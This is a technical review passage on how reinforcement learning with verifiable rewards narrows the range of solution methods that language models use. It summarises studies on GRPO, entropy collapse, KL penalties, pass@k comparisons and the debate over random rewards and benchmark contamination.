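Accuracy rises from 40 to 92 percent, so a developer who tracked only the reward would see a successful run. The positives-first method gains probability at first, while the wrong responses lose it. It then declines, although training never penalizes it, because its score grows more slowly than that of the left-to-right method and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

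Lochab and colleagues compare this to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with more balls of the same color, so early luck affects all the later draws. Starting with equal probabilities doesn't prevent this, because samples are usually uneven. If two methods are equally likely, eight correct responses split four and four only 27 percent of the time.

### When a method stops appearing

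A method with a probability of 0.01 appears in about 8 percent of groups of eight (1 − 0.99⁸). In the other 92 percent, its score doesn't change, but its probability does, because the other scores change. In the example above, the probability of a method that was never sampled would rise slightly in the first two updates, as the wrong responses become less likely, and fall from the third update on.

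A method at 1 percent still appears about once in 13 groups, so Lochab and colleagues go too far when they call the loss irreversible for a method this rare. But a method at 0.01 percent would appear about once in 1,250 groups, and their language-model runs went through the training problems only twice. Larger groups help, since a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance of containing a method at 1 percent.

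### An update rule that keeps the ratio

The widening ratio depends on an assumption, that training takes ordinary gradient steps on softmax scores. Suppose the trainer instead multiplied each probability by an exponential factor and rescaled the results to add up to 1:

New πⱼ = πⱼ × exp(η × Aⱼ) / (sum over all options)

Both correct methods have an advantage of +1.22, so at η = 0.1 the update multiplies both probabilities by about 1.13 before rescaling. Their ratio stays at exactly 3, no matter how many updates follow.

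This is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary step changes a score by η × π × A on average, while a natural one changes it by η × A. The extra factor of π favors common methods. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also finds this factor in gradient ascent, and notes that the natural version gives the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which each option grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff.

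This explains why *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives that GRPO leaves the ratio between two correct responses almost unchanged on average, whereas Lochab and colleagues derive that the ratio grows. They disagree about how an update changes probabilities, not about the reward. Even if the ratio stays almost unchanged on average, chance differences between samples can still reduce variety, because nothing restores the balance once it is lost. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* also finds that STaR, an older method that trains a model on its own correct solutions, favors the more common response, with a formula of the same form as Lochab and colleagues'.

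The ratio also stays the same only if the methods are equally reliable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that under the natural gradient, each method's weight is its starting weight multiplied by exp(τ × f), where f is its success rate and τ measures the amount of training. If two methods start out equally common and succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time, the first is e² (about 7.4) times as common as the second by τ = 20. Dropping the less reliable method raises average accuracy, but that method may be the only one that works on certain problems.

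The two rules are best seen as simple cases at opposite ends of a range, from steady concentration to no systematic change. A language model does not match either exactly. It builds each response from many token choices that all depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one solution also changes the probability of others.

### Three right answers out of twenty

Lochab and colleagues tested their explanation on a toy policy with 20 outputs, three of them correct. The policy had a separate softmax score for each output, so they could read every probability exactly. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using a reward that made no errors and no KL penalty, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

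To measure the remaining variety, they used entropy, which for a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy, H, is 0 when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. Lochab and colleagues computed it over only the three correct outputs. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of options, which would be 3 if the three outputs were equally likely.

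When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs. Entropy ended at about 16 percent of its maximum, equivalent to about 1.2 effective outputs, down from 2.6. With a more even starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the initially most common output again dominated in every run, and entropy ended at 32 percent of its maximum, or about 1.4 effective outputs.

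When the three outputs started out equal, one still came to dominate in each of the five runs. One output dominated in three runs, and each of the other two dominated in one. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so accuracy did not reflect the loss of variety.

These results confirm the derivation for a policy that satisfies its assumptions. But the policy had a separate score for each output and trained on a single problem, so the results are only weak evidence of how fast a language model would lose variety.

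### A milder effect in language models

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and Druchyna, 2026) found that as training went on, language models put more of their probability on fewer correct solutions, while accuracy held steady or improved. The researchers tested this on ModeBench, a benchmark they built from tasks with several valid solutions, such as coloring a graph in one of six permitted ways. The benchmark's checker reports both whether a response is correct and which solution it gives. The researchers also found that the leading commercial models were already highly concentrated.

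ModeBench counts different final answers, but most mathematics problems have one answer and several ways to reach it. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) studied these methods in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five related algorithms. They then sampled responses to a fixed set of 200 problems, kept the correct solutions with sound reasoning, and grouped them by main strategy. A human audit supported the grouping.

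After training with GRPO, the smaller model kept 94 percent of its effective number of strategies and the larger one kept 90 percent. Across all six algorithms, the figures ranged from 84 to almost 100 percent. Every trained model lost some variety, but far less than the toy policy, which started at 4:2:1 and kept only about 46 percent of its effective number of outputs.

Repetition may explain much of the gap. The toy policy trained on the same problem 300 times, while Yu and colleagues used each training problem once. A small imbalance on one problem could therefore grow only if the model learned a general habit, such as preferring algebra to geometry. Yu and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and may have limited how much the models could change. They tested only one model family and ran each algorithm once per model size, so differences of a few points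 between algorithms may be due to chance.

### Entropy collapse

Measuring the variety of a model's strategies takes a lot of work, so developers usually track token entropy instead. This is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens in its responses. It is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of every token it writes.

Cui and colleagues measured token entropy while training 11 base models on mathematics and programming. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. By default, training used no KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and leveled off. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93 percent.

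They found that one curve fitted the relation between the two quantities:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on the test problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and training set. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be about 34 percent at an entropy of 0.6 and 48 percent at 0.1, and could not exceed 50 percent, its value at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for performance until no entropy is left.

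For the Qwen2.5 family, the curve fitted to the first 36 training steps also predicted accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Changing the training algorithm hardly affected the curve's constants.

Accuracy rises and entropy falls as training proceeds, so a smooth curve could fit the two well even if falling entropy didn't cause the gains. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, since researchers using other models or training data had seen different entropy patterns.

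They have stronger evidence for why entropy falls. For a softmax policy, a small update changes entropy by approximately:

Change in H ≈ −covariance(ln π, change in score)

The covariance is positive when the scores of already likely options rise or those of unlikely options fall. Reinforcing a common correct response therefore tends to lower entropy, and reinforcing a rare one tends to raise it. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was also higher on easier problems.

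*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links the fall in entropy to poor calibration, meaning that a model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. The models whose entropy collapsed most were also the worst calibrated.

### Why overall entropy is a poor guide

Low entropy can mean that a model has lost correct methods or that it has stopped making mistakes. Suppose the 60 percent of responses that are wrong in the arithmetic example consist of 60 different answers, each with a probability of 1 percent. The table gives the entropy over whole responses, counting each method or wrong answer as one option.

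| Policy | Left to right | Positives first | Wrong | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.35 |
| Mistakes removed, both methods kept | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.56 |
| Only one method left | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Removing the mistakes accounts for 2.79 of the total 3.35 fall in entropy and leaves the ratio of the two methods unchanged at 3 to 1. Losing the positives-first method accounts for the remaining 0.56. A developer who saw only that entropy had fallen by more than 80 percent couldn't tell whether the policy had lost any variety worth keeping.

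Yu and colleagues separate these effects with an exact formula. If p is the probability of a correct response, the entropy over complete responses is:

H = h(p) + p × H(correct) + (1 − p) × H(wrong)

The term h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the response will be correct. H(correct) and H(wrong) are the entropies within the correct and wrong responses. For the untrained policy in the table, the three terms are 0.67, 0.22 and 2.46, so the wrong responses contribute most of the entropy. Yu and colleagues call entropy separated in this way reward-conditioned. They further divide the correct part into variety between strategies and variety in how the model words the same strategy. They count only a loss of variety between strategies as a collapse.

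In their experiments, token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in correct ones for both base models and all the trained models they reported. Differences in difficulty could explain part of this, since hard problems produce more wrong responses, so they also compared wrong and correct responses to the same problems. The ratio of entropy in wrong responses to entropy in correct ones was still above 1 in all 12 cases, and the confidence interval excluded 1 in 10 of them.

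The algorithms' ranking by overall entropy also did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO, a variant of GRPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. It still scored 61.0 percent on MATH-500 with the smaller model and 71.0 percent with the larger one, only slightly below GRPO's 63.8 and 71.8 percent.

Yu and colleagues also tested Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, two of Cui and colleagues' methods for slowing the fall in entropy. With the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy but kept 96.0 percent of the effective strategies, while KL-Cov ended with more entropy and kept 94.8 percent. With only one run each, the difference is too small to rank the two methods, but there is no sign that KL-Cov's extra entropy preserved more strategies.

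Entropy was still somewhat informative, since GTPO also kept the fewest strategies at both model sizes (84 and 86 percent) and solved the fewest problems in 64 attempts. Near-zero entropy may therefore be a useful warning of lost variety, though moderate differences in entropy are weak evidence of it. Yu and colleagues' results also support Cui and colleagues' account of the mechanism, since the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. The formula can explain why a model became more certain, but not whether the model stopped making mistakes or stopped using valid methods.

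### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty might seem to protect variety, because it keeps the policy close to its base model, which usually solves problems in more ways than the trained one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out what the penalty does at the optimum, where training has maximized the reward minus the penalty. For the most common form of the penalty, the best policy is:

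π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

R(y) is the reward for response y, and β is the strength of the penalty. For two responses, this gives:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

If both responses are correct, their rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model. The strength of the penalty does not change this ratio. It affects only how much probability remains on wrong responses, as the arithmetic example shows.

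| Penalty strength β | Left to right | Positives first | Wrong | Ratio of the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3 |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 25% | Under 0.1% | 3 |

The penalty therefore counteracts the widening ratio in Lochab and colleagues' analysis, but it also preserves any imbalance in the base model. A correct method that is a hundred times rarer than another in the base model stays a hundred times rarer at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues call this a collapse by design, because they count a policy as diverse only if it gives a high probability to every good response. By a weaker standard, which only requires the trained policy to keep the balance it started with, the optimum loses no diversity. Mroueh's idealized version of GRPO also preserves the ratio, because it multiplies the probability of every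 accepted response by the same factor.

Small differences in reward can upset this balance. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. If correct responses also earn a small bonus for format or style, and one method earns it more often, the optimum can shift almost entirely to that method. A reward based only on correctness avoids this particular cause of concentration.

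The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which a real run may never reach. The trainer estimates the penalty from sampled responses, so the penalty does little to preserve a method that has almost vanished from the samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes a pressure toward collapse that comes from maximizing average reward, and that developers have to tune its strength carefully. A strong penalty leaves more wrong responses, as in the second row of the table, and a weak one may not maintain the ratio. Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lochab and colleagues set it to zero in all their experiments and instead propose giving rarer correct responses a larger share of the update.

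## How much variety is lost

Yu and colleagues' trained models kept most of their solution strategies, but other researchers have found that training can leave a model unable to solve some problems at all. Most of these researchers compare pass@1 with pass@k at a large k, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 10 percent of its attempts. After training, the model solves one of them in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the other.

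| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

On a single attempt, the trained model is more than four times as accurate as the base model. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts and almost always solves both problems with 64.

### Three meanings of diversity

Researchers use the word "diversity" for three different quantities:

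| What they count | Usual measure | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | Pass@k at a large k | The model no longer solves one of the two problems, even in 64 attempts |
| Distinct answers | How widely the final answers to a problem are spread | The model used to give 79.637 and several wrong answers, and now gives only 79.637 |
| Distinct methods | How many routes the model takes to a correct answer | The model always works from left to right |

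When a problem has only one right answer, a model that gives fewer distinct answers is mostly giving fewer distinct wrong ones. If the model uses fewer methods to solve the problem, pass@k may not change.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of a loss, measured by the number of problems solved. For mathematics, the researchers compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR. These were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and one Llama model with 8 billion. They used six benchmarks and drew between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem. They also tested Qwen-based models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

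The trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts (k). *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer Qwen3 base models only up to k = 16, and GRPO raised pass@16 in 11 of 12 comparisons.

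Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by another 3.2 points but reduced pass@256 by 4.4 points. A comparison of six algorithms gives the same figures for GRPO as at step 150, and three of the other algorithms ended with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. Most of the loss in this experiment therefore came from training beyond step 150.

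Yue and colleagues argue from these results that RLVR selects among reasoning paths the base model already had and adds no new ones. On the 2024 AIME, their 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The overlap was nearly as complete on a sample of programming problems, where the trained model missed four problems the base model solved and solved one the base model missed.

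In a test on only two problems, the base model was already quite likely to write solutions like the trained model's. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts (k), which suggests that a model can learn new methods from a stronger teacher.

Whether a path was "already there" is a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible response some probability and would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a few hundred attempts are practical. Still, if training raises a success rate from 1 in 500 to 9 in 10, it's hard to say whether the model has learned to solve the problem or has only become more reliable at it.

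Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Adding a weak KL penalty, which in theory should help preserve the base model's variety, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Problems gained and problems lost

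An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did. They drew up to 8,192 responses per mathematics problem for most models, and up to 16,384 for some puzzles.

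| Trained model | Parameters | Share of earlier successes kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 93% | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 97% | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 98% | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 99% | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 99% | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but the losses were small compared with the number of questions the models could still solve. The losses were smallest for the two largest models, but the models also differed in starting point and training recipe, so size may not be the reason.

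Chance affects these counts. If a solution occurs on average once in 8,192 attempts, a run of 8,192 attempts will miss it about 37 percent of the time. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. Chance could explain the difference between 16 and 23, but hardly the difference between 48 and 175.

The lost questions matter less to someone who gives a model one attempt at each question. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 percent, while the starting model needed up to 2,048 attempts per question to solve every question. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 percent, but after 1,024 attempts per question the starting model had solved 40 percent of the questions and the trained model 30 percent.

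Wu and colleagues also measured the variety of final answers, using their entropy across 32 responses to each problem. For ProRL, this entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66 as accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent. Wrong answers count toward it, so much of the fall may reflect fewer mistakes. Token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 over the same training, which shows that a model's answers can become more alike even as its next word becomes less predictable.

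Another experiment compared RLVR with fine-tuning on example solutions, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same dataset. On Minerva, the RLVR model, trained with DAPO, scored higher than the fine-tuned model on one attempt (40.8 percent against 36.0). But after 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model reached 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 and the DAPO model 55.1. Fine-tuning didn't reduce the number of problems solved on any of the six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. Better accuracy therefore doesn't have to come with narrowing, though fine-tuning has the advantage of worked solutions to imitate.

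### Right answers by luck

With enough attempts, a model can find the right answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64 percent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k at large k therefore gives base models too much credit.

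Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, still counts problems solved, but it accepts a response only if the answer is right and the written reasoning is correct and complete. They applied the measure to Qwen2.5-32B and to the model that the DAPO team had trained from it. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand.

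The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead under the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data was collected.

The stricter measure made less difference on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement, perhaps because DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers and many of Minerva's do not.

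Yue and colleagues also checked for luck by reading the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but this sample is too small to support a conclusion. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where luck is a less likely explanation because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

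Luck therefore seems to explain some of the base model's advantage on AIME but not the whole pattern. Wen and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and their judge may have graded the base model more harshly if it skipped steps that the trained model wrote out.

They also offer a reason why rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30 percent of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed ones 20 percent. The average reward is 0.41, which gives sound attempts an average advantage of about +1.00 and flawed ones −0.43. Training favors sound reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

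The effect holds only on average. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Longer and broader training

Another reply is that most experiments end too soon and use too narrow a range of problems. Liu and colleagues argued this in their 2025 work on ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), whose models appear in the table of gains and losses. As Wen and colleagues summarize the argument, earlier runs may have covered only one field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore.

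ProRL is a version of GRPO designed for long training runs. It sets separate limits for raising and lowering a token's probability, leaves out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps a KL penalty. It periodically resets the penalty's reference model so the policy can keep moving away from its starting point. It started from a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

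There is good evidence that ProRL found new solutions. Wu and colleagues identified three kinds of puzzle on which an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model even at the largest number of attempts they tested. Of the 48 questions that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that a model has more to learn in fields its earlier training covered less well.

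But version 2 also lost 113 questions outside mathematics, nearly three times as many as it gained there. Wen and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues had acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Mingjie Liu, first author of the ProRL paper, is also one of Wu's co-authors, so the disagreement is more about which part of the data to emphasize than about the data themselves.

More training steps alone don't seem to be enough. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model for 300 steps. On AIME 2025, the trained model briefly solved one more problem than the starting model, then fell behind it. On a larger set of olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent, mostly in the second half of the run. If ProRL did better at finding new solutions, its broader range of problems or its resets may explain more of the improvement than its length does.

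### Gains hidden by overtraining

A model's pass@k can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, if it has lost the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, but that continued training on problems they can already solve hides the gains.

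Their argument starts from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by that increase multiplied by:

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 256, this multiplier is about 198 when p is 0.001 and practically zero when p is 1/8. One correct rollout in a group of eight suggests a success rate of roughly 1/8, at which pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't raise pass@256. GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every rollout fails, so nearly all of its updates come from problems where pass@256 is already close to 1.

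Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, going through the full set 20 times. They used a simpler algorithm than GRPO, with rewards of +1 and −1. The table averages the results on Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs added 0.4 points of accuracy and accounted for about half of the loss in pass@256. By the end, 64 percent of the training problems had at least seven correct rollouts out of eight, up from 16 percent at the start.

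To look for gains, the researchers tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of the apparent gains may be chance, since a model with a 0.2 percent success rate on a problem would fail all 256 attempts about 60 percent of the time.

In a second, more direct test, they trained a version only on problems for which all eight rollouts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The more successes the training problems had, the larger the losses in pass@256. But when every attempt in a group fails, training can only make those attempts less likely, which pushes the model to try something else. The gain may therefore reflect a wider search more than a newly learned method.

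These results weaken the claim that RLVR adds nothing to what a base model can do. They also confirm that ordinary training produces a net loss, which in this experiment had already reached 4.5 points after five epochs.

### Methods the model no longer starts

The studies so far mostly count problems solved. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, counted distinct solutions and examined where in a response the model loses them. A model may stop trying a valid method, or it may still try the method but fail to carry it through.

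The researchers used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so they knew which ones a model had missed. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and called each opening an entrance.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and also tested public checkpoints of a related 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Each model made 320 attempts at each puzzle, with 150 puzzles in the PPO run and 135 in the GRPO run.

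| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The share of solutions found fell by two-thirds between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run. Only part of this drop came from puzzles that the model solved at step 50 but no longer solved at step 275. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both checkpoints, the share still fell from 56.4 to 28.6 percent.

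The measured loss depends on the starting point, however. Zhou and Li measured it from step 50 because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3 percent of its answers in a valid format. The final model solved more puzzles than the untrained one and found slightly more solutions. Early training made many solutions reachable in practice, and later training removed most of them.

Zhou and Li tested whether the model could finish a solution once it was started. They wrote the first few words of a response, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. The late PPO model completed a solution from a given group in 21.2 percent of attempts with this help, compared with 1.8 percent without it. The higher rate isn't far below the model's ordinary success rate of 28.5 percent, so the model could carry out many of the methods it had stopped choosing.

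The PPO model had become better at completing solutions from supplied openings, up from only 11.3 percent at step 50. The GRPO model also improved, from 13.1 to 18.8 percent. Zhou and Li then looked at 28 groups of solutions that the PPO model had found at step 50 but that the step 275 model never found in 320 attempts without a supplied opening. When given the opening, the step 275 model completed them 52.9 percent of the time, about as often as before.

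The probabilities of individual tokens also changed most early in the solution. On valid solutions, the PPO checkpoint from step 275 gave the tokens before the first operation much lower probabilities than the checkpoint from step 25 did. The change per token was 16 times as large before the first operation as in the rest of the solution, and 11 times as large in the GRPO run.

Countdown solutions are very short, so finishing one is easier than finishing a long proof. For ordinary mathematics problems, no program can list every solution. Zhou and Li therefore used the variety of first calculations as a rough measure of the variety of methods. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after RLVR on six benchmarks.

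Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, hardly changed. It rose from 75.4 to 76.0 percent for the smaller model and stayed at 77.4 percent for the larger one. But the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30 percent for the smaller model and 41 percent for the larger one. A study that measured only pass@64 would have found no loss of variety in these models.

One grade-school problem illustrates the loss of variety. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than planned, drops 5, and has 110 left. The base model worked backward from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After RLVR, the model never did so in 64 attempts, and it set up an equation in 53 of them. Both versions solved the problem, but the trained one did so more reliably.

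Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that the models had stopped using. From these starts, the models reached the right answer 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH-500. Zhou and Li found that longer solutions give a model more chances to fail after a good start, so the ability to finish a solution also limits performance on harder problems.

OLMo 3, which is outside the Qwen family, lost much less variety. Its developers fine-tuned it on example solutions and then on preferences before RLVR. RLVR then raised pass@1 from 50.8 to 61.3 percent and pass@64 from 78.4 to 82.8 percent, while the entropy of the first calculation fell by only about 10 percent. This shows that RLVR can improve accuracy without a large loss of methods, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the training recipe limited the loss.

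### Random rewards and habitual reasoning

If training often selects among abilities a model already has, even a reward that carries no information might sometimes raise its scores. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 about three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. The paper measured average accuracy, not any of the three kinds of diversity, but its explanation for the gain involves a narrowing of methods.

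*Spurious Rewards* traces the gain to GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping limits the change in a token's probability to 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because that would take it above 1, so clipping never blocks an upward push. It does block downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. When the direction is random, the upward pushes therefore outweigh the downward ones on average, and common choices become more common.

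Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned in a style that resembles computer code. On this account, random rewards made it use this style more often, and the style happened to work well on MATH-500. The model became more accurate because its reasoning became more uniform, even though the reward never favored correct answers. Other model families may have benefited less because their usual styles were less useful.

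Other researchers suspect that the test was compromised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards prompt Qwen models to recall memorized answers. In support of this, Qwen can complete many MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60 percent of each. Gupta and Joshi also report that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. In one study they describe, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of leaked problems.

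*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. Its experiments used training problems that do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. But using clean training problems can't rule out that the model had already memorized test answers, and the paper acknowledges that others have found contamination in MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi describe a further objection to the clipping account, that the bias is too small to carry much signal and that models outside the Qwen family also improve. On this view, the gains depend on how strong the model already is.

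Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the simpler possibility that some of the reported gains come from a low starting score. Qwen's developers tested their models with a few worked examples in the prompt, while some later studies gave none. If adding examples improves the base model as much as training does, the training may have taught it little more than how to answer a question without examples.

A more recent experiment suggests that neither leaked problems nor Qwen's particular habits can be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. With the instruction to solve a mathematics problem kept in place, an OLMo 2 checkpoint rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 percent on held-out problems, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B followed the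 same pattern. The training questions had no answers to memorize, so the instruction must have brought out useful behavior for the updates to reinforce.

None of these explanations is generally accepted, and more than one may be right. Under any of them, a rise in pass@1 does not by itself show that the reward taught a model anything. Correct rewards may still do more than strengthen habits, since they brought larger gains even on MATH-500.

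### Mostly small Qwen models

The dispute over random rewards also affects the evidence on variety, because much of that evidence comes from the same models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues relied on one Qwen model and its trained version. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that may have already seen some of the test problems. Memorized answers could distort pass@k as well as accuracy, since a base model might reproduce a memorized answer in one of hundreds of attempts and count as having solved the problem.

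The exceptions gave mixed results. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossing in a Llama model, and in Wu and colleagues' tests a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 83 mathematics problems and lost 104. Phi-4-reasoning-plus showed almost no net loss, and OLMo 3 solved more problems in 64 attempts after RLVR than before. The pass@k comparisons in these studies only covered models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they give little indication of how much variety a model the size of R1, with 671 billion, would lose.

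## Whether resistance to hacking has to cost variety

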